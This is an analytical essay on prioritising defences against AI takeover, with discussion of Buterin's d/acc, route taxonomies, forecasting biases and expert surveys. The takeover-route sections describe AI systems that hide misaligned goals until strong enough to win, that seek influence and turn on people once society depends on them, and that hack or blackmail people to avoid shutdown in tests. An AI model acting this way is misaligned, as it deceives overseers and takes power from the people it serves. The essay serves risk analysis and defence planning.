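# Weighting defences against AI takeover by the likelihood of each route

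## Defensive technology and the question of coverage

AI takeover is an outcome in which humans lose control of their future, either to AI systems or to people who command such systems. Each way this could happen is a takeover route. In a sudden takeover, AI systems deliberately seize power within days to months, for example by hacking or by releasing a pathogen. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize power or hold it permanently. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power.

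Much technical safety work tries to prevent takeover by aligning AI systems, which means making them more likely to do good things and less likely to do bad ones. Other people assume that alignment may fail somewhere, and try to make the rest of the world harder to take over. A prominent advocate of this approach is Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum (Fortune, 2023). *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) replies to a widely read scenario in which a superhuman AI wipes out humanity. Buterin argues that how easily a leading AI could dispose of everyone else depends on how well they can defend themselves, which people can change. If the AI could do so at will, its benevolence would be the only thing left to work on. He also thinks that racing to build one dominant AI, on the assumption that it will be aligned, removes the countermeasures people would need if the alignment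 were faulty.

Buterin wants to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down the wolves. Hunting the wolves means finding every potential attacker. In practice, that requires a single power with universal surveillance, and a capable AI could subvert that apparatus and use it to attack. Armour works whoever the attacker is. Buterin wants these defences in addition to alignment research, transparency rules for AI companies and a slower approach to superintelligence. He calls his own arguments speculative.

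### Buterin's programme

The programme behind this advice dates from November 2023, when Buterin (2023) published *My techno-optimism*. It replied to a manifesto from the previous month, in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that technology and markets would bring a brighter future. Buterin agreed that technology had done enormous good and that even a decade of delay would be very harmful. But he thought it mattered which technologies were developed, because some improve the world more reliably than others and some can undo the harm that others do. He did not expect the pursuit of profit to lead people to develop these.

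Buterin called the programme d/acc, a play on e/acc, or "effective accelerationism", whose followers want all technology to progress faster. The d stands for defence, decentralisation, democracy and "differential". Buterin acknowledges that "differential" comes from an older idea in the effective altruism movement: speed up the technologies that protect people and discourage the ones that help attackers. Within two days, Nielsen (2023) pointed out in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay left open what would steer investment towards defence if profit will not. Nielsen added that safety is often a public good, which markets tend to undersupply.

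Buterin uses "attack" broadly, to mean anything that goes against other people's interests and that they feel the need to react to. A technology favours defence if it makes attacks harder to carry out, ideally without a large central authority to run it. He thinks such technology can make people freer as well as safer. Where attack is easy, people live with constant conflict until a strongman offers protection and then stays in power permanently. People have less need of a protector when defence is easy, so they can govern themselves more loosely. His main example is Switzerland, whose mountains helped a country of devolved cantons and frequent referendums to survive, and he contrasts it with the open Eurasian steppe. Both cases are hand-picked and concern geography rather than technology, so they make the link between defence and freedom plausible but don't establish it.

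For the same reason, he distrusts safety plans that put one organisation in charge of advanced AI. He ran nine small social-media polls asking whether people would prefer a single body to monopolise advanced AI for a decade or a ten-year delay for everyone. A majority chose the delay in all nine, whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The polls reached mostly his own followers, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but they do show the views he and his audience start with. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, he said he takes seriously both the fear that AI will kill everyone and the fear that it will create a totalitarian world government.

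### The fields of defence

In his 2023 essay, Buterin divides defensive technology into four fields, starting with a split between the world of atoms and the world of bits. He divides atoms by scale, into physical defence (large) and biological defence (small). He divides bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where this is obvious, such as someone emptying your bank account, and information defence covers cases where it is open to dispute, such as someone spreading a misleading story.

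For physical defence, he gives more weight to resilient infrastructure than to missile shields. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so tools that let people live without long supply chains would save many lives and be of little use to an aggressor.

He has put money into biological defence. Balvi, a funding organisation that grew out of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall, pays for open-source work on air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests, vaccines and the early detection of outbreaks. The aim is to have a locally made vaccine or other preventive within a month of a pandemic's start, with cleaner indoor air slowing the spread until then. Filters work against both natural and engineered viruses, so nobody has to know in advance which is coming.

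Buterin's list of cyber defences includes browsers that wall programs off from a user's files, hardened operating systems and hardware keys that replace passwords. It also includes blockchains, which are shared records that no single party controls, and zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to let people prove one fact about themselves, such as citizenship of a country, without revealing anything else.

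Information defence includes Community Notes, which attaches corrections to Twitter posts when users from across the political spectrum approve the corrections, and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Buterin admits that the label fits some of these tools poorly. Pol.is, a program that helps a community find agreement between opposing groups, does not protect anyone from a particular attacker. He suggests "democracy acceleration" as a better name for some of this work, and thinks such tools could improve the governance of the institutions that build AI.

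### What the 2025 review added

By the start of 2025 the programme had its own events and a recognisable community. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, reviewed the first year and added neurotechnology to the original four pillars. He hopes that brain-computer interfaces and related devices will let people think with AI instead of handing their thinking over to it. He also drew a new distinction between technologies that help people survive and technologies that help them thrive, and argued that the two tend to share underlying science.

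Buterin made the larger change in response to critics in AI safety. They had told him that human-level AI is perhaps three years away and superintelligence another three after that, so there isn't time to build all these defences, and someone must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this the most compelling argument against his first essay, and he proposed two measures in case it is right.

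The milder one is legal liability for harm. He would place much of it on AI users, to push them towards systems that stay under human direction, and some on the companies that build or host the models. His more original suggestion is to make owners liable for any of their equipment that an AI takes over during a catastrophe. A hospital, laboratory or cloud company would then have a financial reason to secure its machines beforehand.

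If liability proved too weak, Buterin would build the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would carry a component that lets them run only if they receive new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signatories could not keep one country's machines running while stopping another's. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries would be the most likely culprits in a disaster with superintelligent AI, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

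He calls both measures stopgaps. He estimates that in about five years a laptop will be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today, so a pause is worth having only if people use the time to build something that lasts. Well into the second half of the text, Buterin asks how an AI would take over the world. He answers that it could hack our computers, which calls for cyber defence; create a "super-plague", which calls for biological defence; or persuade us, "either to trust it, or to distrust each other", which calls for information defence.

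That list has no entry for physical defence or neurotechnology, or for any route through the economy or institutions. None of its three headings would cover a world in which companies and ministries hand their work to AI, one sensible decision at a time, until people decide very little.

### The charge

The case against d/acc joins two claims. One is that many forecasters rate the gradual capture of the economy and of institutions as the likeliest route to takeover. The other is that d/acc gives this route little attention, and prefers threats that are vivid and tractable, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. (Tractability here means how much one more unit of effort lowers the chance that a route succeeds.)

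Both are claims of fact, and either could be wrong. If forecasters consider sudden takeover the most likely route, or disagree so widely that no route stands out, a programme built around defending against plague and hacking might have its priorities right. If d/acc does a good deal about gradual capture, it has an answer to the charge whatever the forecasters believe. Both claims could also be true without d/acc being at fault, because effort spent on a likely route achieves nothing if nobody knows how to make that route less likely.

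The three-item list from 2025 supports the complaint about attention, though a short illustrative list is weak evidence of what its author worries about. Buterin's 2023 essay counts against the complaint, because it describes a gradual route. He argues that under any real competition, civilisations in which humans take a back seat will outperform those in which humans insist on control, and that people could end up as something like pets. He calls this outcome very hard to escape. Nielsen thought the argument needed more work, and observed that people still run chess even though chess programs far outplay them. The comparison is limited, since people play chess for its own sake and a firm that replaces its staff with software has a different aim.

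The essay also discusses autocracy. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Buterin fears that, with AI to analyse surveillance and robots to fight, a board of five could keep a whole country under its control, perhaps for ever.

He does discuss gradual and institutional dangers at some length, but his answers to them are less concrete than a defence such as an air filter. To keep humans from becoming the machines' pets, he proposes merging with the machines, first through brain-computer interfaces and perhaps later by uploading minds, and he concedes that the later stages "get weird". Against autocracy he offers privacy technology and a general preference for spreading power around. Since he does write about these dangers, the complaint about attention is better put as a question about how much of the work people do under the name of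 d/acc bears on gradual capture.

Takeover risk is one measure of d/acc among several, so a defence that scores badly on it may still be worth its cost. Buterin wrote in 2023 that d/acc should hold up well even if fears about AI prove largely unfounded. He wants protection from natural pandemics, thieves, censors and invading armies, and he wants democracies to last. In the 80,000 Hours interview he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8 or 9%, slightly lower than the year before, partly because progress had seemed to slow. That reason now looks weaker. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, an essay on concentrated power, Buterin (2026) writes that "AI is progressing rapidly". In 2024 people were dealing with chatbots, he says, and in 2026 "we are proving the Riemann Hypothesis", a famous problem in mathematics. But even someone with a much higher estimate of the danger could want cleaner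 air in schools to reduce ordinary flu.

### Portfolios and coverage

A defensive portfolio is the set of defences that a funder, a movement or a government supports, and the effort given to each. For a foundation, this is roughly its list of grants. A movement's portfolio is harder to define because nobody holds the budget. The d/acc portfolio includes Balvi's grants, volunteers' time and commercial start-ups. 80,000 Hours describes a programme at the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First, inspired by the 2023 essay, that pays founders' living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. Such investment will tend to go to defences that somebody can sell.

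Grants can lean the same way for other reasons. Buterin has spent years on quadratic funding, in which many small donors steer a common pot of money. He reports critics' complaint that it soon becomes a popularity contest, with money going to projects in the public eye and none to background work that everyone depends on. He was describing software, but defences against a slow threat with no obvious villain might well fare as badly.

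Coverage is the share of a portfolio's effort that addresses a given route. For example, a hypothetical funder might spend 50% of its budget on vaccines and air filters, 30% on secure software and 20% on tools for public deliberation. Its coverage of an engineered plague is 50%, and its coverage of hacking is 30%. Its coverage of gradual disempowerment could be anything from zero to 20%, depending on whether better deliberation would help citizens keep control of institutions that AI increasingly runs, and the funder's figure would rest on a judgement that someone has to defend. Coverage measures effort, not results, so the 30% spent on secure software might buy a great deal of security or very little.

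To judge a portfolio of defences, an evaluator can first list the takeover routes so that they neither overlap nor leave gaps, then estimate how probable each one is and measure how much of the present effort addresses it. The next step is to estimate how much risk each defence removes. This depends on how likely the route is, how much the defence lowers its chance of success, and whether a blocked attacker could switch to another route. Finally, the evaluator can repeat the calculation with the probabilities of people who disagree, to see whether the same portfolio still performs best.

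## How to list the takeover routes

Buterin's short list of ways an AI could take over the world is hacking, a plague and persuasion, all of which are means of attack. Gradual disempowerment is a process that needs no attacker. Asking whether a pandemic or gradual disempowerment is the likelier route is like asking whether more burglaries happen with a crowbar or at night. Some burglars use a crowbar at night, so adding the two figures counts those burglaries twice.

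A usable list has to separate three questions: who ends up with the power, how fast the takeover happens, and by what means. Power could go to AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend ("misaligned" AI), to people who command obedient AI, or to nobody in particular. The means could include a biological attack, hacking, persuasion, money or military force.

Published lists often group routes in which an AI tries to take control with routes in which people lose control without any AI seeking it. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (2026), sort expert opinion into three doctrines, one of which predicts that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligent AI. Under this doctrine they include both an AI that cooperates at first and then suddenly turns hostile, and a slow transfer of control as AI replaces people throughout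 the economy and politics. Their examples of how this could happen include an AI's escape from its computing environment, manipulation, and people's growing reliance on AI. Unlike the other two, reliance can grow without any AI trying to increase it. The grouping suits a study of expert disagreement. It is less useful for choosing defences, because better security at a data centre might stop an escape but would not reduce reliance.

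*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closer to what a defender needs, because it codes each risk on several separate dimensions. It codes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. But the word "gradual" is still ambiguous. In the paper's definition, small disruptions weaken society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe, so a slow build-up ends suddenly. Other writers use "gradual" for a process with no such event. A list therefore has to specify whether the preparation is slow or the loss of control itself is.

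### Sudden takeover

In the familiar story, developers build an AI that outperforms the best humans at work that confers power. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives scientific research, military and political strategy, engineering and persuasion as examples, and adds that the system must make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Those objectives turn out to differ from the ones its developers intended. While the AI is weak it behaves well, since people would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. Later it gains, perhaps by speeding up AI research, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. It then takes over by whatever means work best.

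Amadori and colleagues cite tests by the AI company Anthropic and Palisade Research in which AI systems hacked or blackmailed people to preserve themselves. These tests are good evidence that AI systems sometimes resist shutdown, but weaker evidence that one would plan a takeover and hide the plan until it could win.

### Christiano's two scenarios

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that failure would probably look different from the familiar story. His essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways things could go if nobody works out how to make AI systems try to do what people want. If AI progressed fast enough, he expected something closer to the familiar story, because the trouble would start inside one laboratory before the rest of the world had adopted much AI.

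Christiano calls one scenario "going out with a whimper". Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, and machine learning is trial and error on a very large scale. People can use it to find out how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. In this scenario, AI therefore makes institutions far better at raising profits or lowering reported crime, but these measures stop reflecting what they were meant to track. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers mislead them about what their money achieves. For a time people notice and repair the measures. Eventually the repairs become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand them over to AI systems that also pursue a measurable goal. Countries that slow down fall behind. Christiano doubts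 that there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

In "Going out with a bang", the adversaries are AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and these systems will score well because good performance gains them influence. At first they earn money for themselves and their owners, give reasonable policy advice and look harmless. Occasionally one misbehaves openly, for example an automated company that runs off with the money, and people correct the fault. If people are good at correcting small faults, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would warn them of a larger one. Eventually society depends on so much automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, and the influence-seeking systems no longer have a reason to behave well. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during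 a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when one failure sets off others.

He also describes a quieter scenario, in which AI systems take over without an identifiable battle. As armies and bureaucracies automate, a military leader may one day issue an order and find that the machines ignore it. Any attempt to respond runs into the same problem, and AI systems with aims of their own are then in charge.

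Christiano says he does not know how often training would produce influence-seekers. He also concedes that any precise account of a catastrophe is very unlikely to be correct. This is a reason to list broad classes of route and treat his stories as examples of them.

### Gradual disempowerment

The whimper scenario still depends on AI systems that pursue the wrong things. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI did what its operator asked. It observes that economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests, partly because people keep them that way through deliberate choices such as voting and shopping. The paper suggests that a more important reason may be that these systems have always needed human work and thought to run, a dependence that AI could end.

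They begin with the economy. About 60% of US output has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so people both produce most goods and decide which ones get made. Firms have strong reasons to replace workers with AI, because they can copy it at will, run it without rest, and avoid most of the taxes and rules that apply to employees. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to competitors that don't. People who expect machines to take over an occupation stop training for it, which speeds up the change. As wages shrink, households have less to spend and so less influence over what the economy produces.

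A government depends on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, and they can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. AI reduces a government's dependence on its citizens more than oil does, because it can also do the work of police and soldiers. It could also help a government predict unrest and stop it early.

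Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. This safeguard weakens once AI systems write, select and pass on ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and, they accept, did little harm. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

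These systems can check one another, as when voters tax AI companies or governments regulate the media, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between them can run in any direction. A company that grows rich by replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, win rules that favour more replacement, and grow richer. Fixing one system can also weaken another. If the state taxes AI profits and supports everyone from the proceeds, people keep their incomes, but the state gains leverage over the people who are supposed to control it, because it no longer needs their taxes and they need its payments.

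The process could leave people comfortable but without any say, or price them out of land, energy and eventually food. Kulveit and colleagues regard even the comfortable outcome as an enormous loss, which is as much a value judgement as a forecast.

Their case for the mechanism rests largely on historical comparison. Oil income gives rulers more room to ignore citizens, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so this pressure doesn't always end democracy. The comparison is limited, though, because oil never replaced Norway's civil servants or soldiers, as AI could. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress stalls, or a sudden takeover happens first, gradual disempowerment may never be completed. A forecast for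 this route therefore depends partly on the forecasts for the others.

### AI-enabled human takeover

Buterin's fear of rulers who no longer need other people's obedience also underlies this route. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey one person. Someone inside an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty that ordinary tests miss. Armies and ministries would then adopt the models, which might pass the loyalty on to the successors they help to build. A few people could also keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for strategy, cyberattack and weapons design that nobody else could match.

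Amadori and colleagues describe something similar, which they call "snap coups", and point out that a single engineer or an outside hacker could plant the hidden instruction. The AI is obedient in all these versions, so aligning AI, in the sense of making it do what its operator wants, would not prevent them and could make them easier. The plotters' attempt could also leave the AI in power instead of them, because someone who relies on AI systems to seize a country has to trust those systems to hand it over.

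### Scenarios and means

The table lists the takeover scenarios and the means an AI might use in each. A separate row covers an AI that deliberately gathers power and never needs to strike, as in Christiano's quieter ending.

| Scenario | Biological attack | Hacking | Persuasion | Money | Military force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by AI | Possible weapon | Likely, to escape or seize machines | Possible, to recruit helpers | Possible, earned beforehand | Possible, with captured weapons |
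| Slow deliberate takeover by AI | Not needed | Possible | Central, to win trust | Central, earned in legal business | Control passes to AI as armies automate |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | None | Ordinary advertising, lobbying and AI companions | Central, with no plan behind it | Automated police make protest less effective |
| AI-enabled human takeover | Possible threat | Possible, to plant hidden loyalties | Possible | Possible | Central |

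Nearly every column has entries in several rows, so the means an AI uses doesn't identify the scenario. Money appears in all four rows. Suppose an AI runs profitable companies for five years, buys a laboratory with the proceeds and releases a pathogen. One forecaster would call this a pandemic, another would call it economic capture, and a third might call it gradual disempowerment because it took five years. It is a sudden takeover with a long preparation, because control passes in the final weeks.

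If the same AI keeps its companies and never attacks, the result is a slow deliberate takeover. For years, this would look much like gradual disempowerment from outside, because AI would earn a rising share of income in both cases. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would happen if every AI faithfully did what its owner wanted. The deliberate accumulation would stop, since it depends on an AI with aims of its own, but gradual disempowerment would continue, since it comes from what firms and governments want. Christiano's whimper is harder to classify. It belongs with gradual disempowerment because nobody in particular sets out to take power, but better alignment would do more against it than against the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

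Means still matter to anyone building defences, and an evaluator can calculate their probabilities from those of the scenarios. Suppose, using invented percentages, that sudden takeover makes up 40% of the total risk and half of sudden takeovers would involve a pathogen. AI-enabled human takeover makes up another 25%, and a fifth of those would involve one. If no other scenario does, 25% of takeovers would involve a pathogen (0.40 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2). The evaluator can use this result to weight biological defence without listing "pandemic" as a separate scenario. The percentages for all the means can add up to more than 100%, because one takeover may use several.

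### How the list bends the numbers

Even a tidy list affects the probabilities that people assign to the items on it. *Fault Trees* (1978), by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reports the best-known experiment on this. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. The psychologists showed college students a tree with six main causes of a car failing to start, plus a branch for "all other problems", and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch caused. Other students saw a tree with three of the six causes missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

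*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students moved little of the missing causes' share into "all other problems", where it should have gone if they had noticed the gaps. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience also moved far too little, according to the paper.

| Who saw which tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for the gaps |
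|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 7.8% | n/a |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 6.0% | n/a |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students moved about 16% of the missing share in one case and 28% in the other. Most of the rest went to the causes they could see. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of what they should have. The groups of mechanics were very small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased and still adjusted too little. Mechanics see cars fail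 every day, but nobody has seen an AI takeover, so experts on that subject have had no such practice.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. A short list of takeover routes might therefore lower people's estimate of the total danger, as well as exaggerating the likelihood of the routes it includes.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why people neglect missing branches. People may not think of causes that the list leaves out, they may assign those causes to vaguely worded branches, or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The results suggested that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that vague categories add to the problem. Both problems are likely with takeover routes. A forecaster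 who sees only "hacking", "plague" and "persuasion" may not think of an economy that slowly stops needing people, or may count part of it as persuasion.

Slow routes may be especially easy to leave out. Slovic and colleagues list slowness to notice chronic, cumulative effects as a common way experts overlook paths to disaster. They note that people had long counted mining accidents among the harms of coal before anyone recognised what acid rain did to ecosystems. This is only one example, and they chose it to make the point, but it resembles the complaint against d/acc.

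### What splitting a route does

Adding detail has the opposite effect from leaving branches out. According to *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people judge the probability of descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. Each description has some support in a person's mind, and the judged probability of A as against B is A's support divided by the total support for both. Unpacking a description into its parts usually raises its support, because the parts bring to mind possibilities that the general label did not. Unpacking the alternatives lowers the description's judged probability. "Gradual disempowerment" will therefore tend to get a lower number than "loss of human influence through the job market, through automated government or through AI-made culture", although the two may cover the same futures.

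An evaluator can't assume that every detailed list inflates its total. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found cases in which the judged probabilities of the parts add up to less than that of the whole, as well as cases in which they add up to more.

Listing routes as separate entries introduces another bias, partition dependence. Fox and Clemen (2005) showed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* that people's estimates lean towards an equal share for each entry on a list. They suggest that people start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, supported partition dependence but found it more dependent on context than expected.

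*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models this kind of judgement as a weighted mixture of a person's real support for an event and an equal share for each entry. For a route that fills k of the n entries on a list, the formula can be written as:

judged share = w × real belief + (1 − w) × k/n

Here w is the weight on what the person really believes. Suppose an expert thinks that, if a takeover happens, there is a 40% chance that it is sudden, a 25% chance that people carry it out with AI, and a 35% chance that it is gradual disempowerment. This example sets w to 0.7 for illustration and leaves out other routes for simplicity. With three entries, gradual disempowerment gets 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 1/3, or 34.5%. If it is split into separate entries for the economy, the state and culture, it has three of the five entries, and its total rises to 0.7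 × 35% + 0.3 × 3/5, or 42.5%.

| Route | Real belief | One entry each | Gradual route split in three | Sudden route split in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | 40% | 38% | 34% | 46% |
| AI-enabled human takeover | 25% | 27.5% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 35% | 34.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% |

The expert rates sudden takeover as the most likely route when it is a single entry on the list. If the list-maker splits it into hacking, plague and armed attack, gradual disempowerment moves well ahead of each of them, even though the expert's beliefs have not changed. Any claim that forecasters consider one route most likely therefore needs checking against the list they saw, including the claim about gradual routes in the charge against d/acc.

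Asking the same expert with two different lists allows a rough correction for the pull towards equal shares. The gradual route's total rose by 8 percentage points when its share of the entries rose from 1/3 to 3/5. Dividing 0.08 by the increase in share, about 0.267, gives a pull of 0.3. Removing this pull from either answer recovers the real belief of 35%. The correction works only if the pull is equally strong both times and the expert doesn't remember the earlier answer, so in practice it would give a range.

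Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, observed the same bias across a range of tasks in which people divided money, choices or belief among a fixed set of options. A funder with separate budget lines for vaccines, air filters and outbreak detection, but only one for all institutional measures, may favour biology without having decided to.

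### Rules for a usable list

The evaluator should define the main entries by who ends up with power and whether they set out to take it, with speed and means listed under each entry. If a scenario could fit under two entries, their wording should make clear which one applies. For example, "Classify by how control finally passes, however long the preparation took" would settle where to put an AI that runs companies for five years and then releases a pathogen.

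Each entry needs a similar amount of detail. If gradual disempowerment gets a paragraph on the economy, the state and culture, sudden takeover should get a paragraph too. If there are good reasons to split one route more finely than another, a second group of forecasters should see a different split, so that the evaluator can check how much the list affects the answer. It may also help to ask forecasters how many of 100 possible futures include each route. Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking distorts judgements of frequency less than judgements of probability, though imagined futures may not work as well as real events.

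Finally, the list needs an entry for unlisted routes, and forecasters should write down what might belong there before estimating its probability. One candidate is a whole country using AI to disarm its rivals. Amadori and colleagues report that some experts expect this, and it doesn't quite fit a definition of human takeover that mentions only a person or a small group. If several forecasters write down the same route, it should get its own entry and the forecasters should make new estimates. The remaining estimate for unlisted routes is probably too low. In the car experiment, the right figure was between two and three and a half times the one people gave, so an evaluator who is given 8% for unlisted routes should also run the calculation with 20%.

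## What surveys and forecasts say about the routes

One of the two claims in the case against d/acc is that many forecasters consider gradual capture the most likely route to AI takeover. Testing this claim requires forecasts that compare the routes, ideally by assuming that a takeover happens and dividing 100% among the ways it could happen. Very few people have published such estimates.

The most widely quoted estimates combine all the routes, so two people who both say 50% could disagree completely about how a disaster would happen. People in the field use "p(doom)" for their estimate of the chance that AI causes a disaster on the largest scale. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Amadori and colleagues list estimates of more than 95%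 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pioneered the study of these risks, 50% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose estimate includes deliberate misuse by people.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates a route through catastrophe from a gradual loss of human agency, but gives no numerical estimate. It also points out that each can contribute to the other. Institutions that depend on AI may protect people less well against a catastrophe, and a catastrophe may speed up the loss of control. If so, forecasters will find it hard to assign a case that involves both routes to just one of them.

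### The 2020 survey

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, then gave a probability for each of five scenarios and for "other scenarios". This is close to the ideal question, although the answers are more than six years old.

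| Scenario in the survey | Nearest takeover route | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | Sudden takeover | 16% |
| Many AI systems seek influence, then fail catastrophically (Christiano's "bang") | Takeover by AI after a slow build-up | 16% |
| AI pursues goals that are easy to measure (Christiano's "whimper") | Gradual disempowerment | 18% |
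| AI makes a war between humans catastrophic | None | 15–18% |
| People misuse AI outside such a war | Partly AI-enabled human takeover | 15–18% |
| Other scenarios | Unknown | 25% |

The medians were lower, at 10–12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". (The means add up to more than 100%, probably because the organisers told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.)

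The whimper has the highest mean of the five scenarios, which a critic of d/acc could cite. Its lead is two percentage points, and it disappears if the two scenarios in which AI systems pursue power or hostile goals of their own are grouped together. Those two total 32%, against 18% for the whimper. The whimper accounts for 36% of the combined total for all three scenarios.

The whimper scenario also only partly matches gradual disempowerment, and no listed scenario covered a world in which AI systems obey their owners and people lose influence anyway. Some respondents may have put that world under "other". Respondents described their "other" scenarios in their own words. Most of these had no public write-up at the time, though at least a few were variations on the listed scenarios.

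The five means all lie within two points of 16.7%, the share each of six options gets in an even split. They are this close largely because people with definite views disagreed with each other. Partition dependence, the pull towards equal shares, would also produce this pattern, but the individual answers don't look like even splits. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 64% of respondents gave three or more of the scenarios 10% or less. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the scenario. It would have been zero if everyone had split their answers evenly, and about 28 if six equal groups had each been certain of a different option.

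Respondents' definite views may not be well founded. They rated their confidence on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty one has about a fair die), and the median was 2.

Respondents' jobs also seem to have affected their answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that people in policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, while people in technical work worried more about failures to make AI do what its designers want. The differences were roughly 10% versus 15%, larger than any gap between the five averages, so inviting more people from either field could have changed which scenario ranked first.

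Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate of the likelihood of the single hostile AI scenario since entering the field. The organisers suggest that these respondents may have come to think other disasters would happen first, without finding that scenario any less plausible.

### The nearest thing since

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2020 question. The closest study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which used the Delphi method. In this method, experts answer in several rounds and revise their answers after reading each other's anonymous answers and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks from AI. For each risk in their own area, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years.

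The top level, "catastrophic", can mean more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", so in principle it covers a takeover in which nobody dies. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks with the highest average severity scores. The last column assumes that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

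| Risk | No extra safeguards (95% interval) | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks, which d/acc does a lot to defend against, rank slightly above the centralisation of power, but the intervals overlap so much that the order means little. "Centralisation of power" here means that the owners of AI gain wealth and control at other people's expense, which is closer to AI-enabled human takeover than to a world where nobody is in charge.

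The entry that best matches gradual disempowerment is "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people handing key decisions to AI until they can no longer shape their own lives. It was not among the five most severe risks, though the experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. This appears to count against the claim that experts rate gradual disempowerment as the most likely route.

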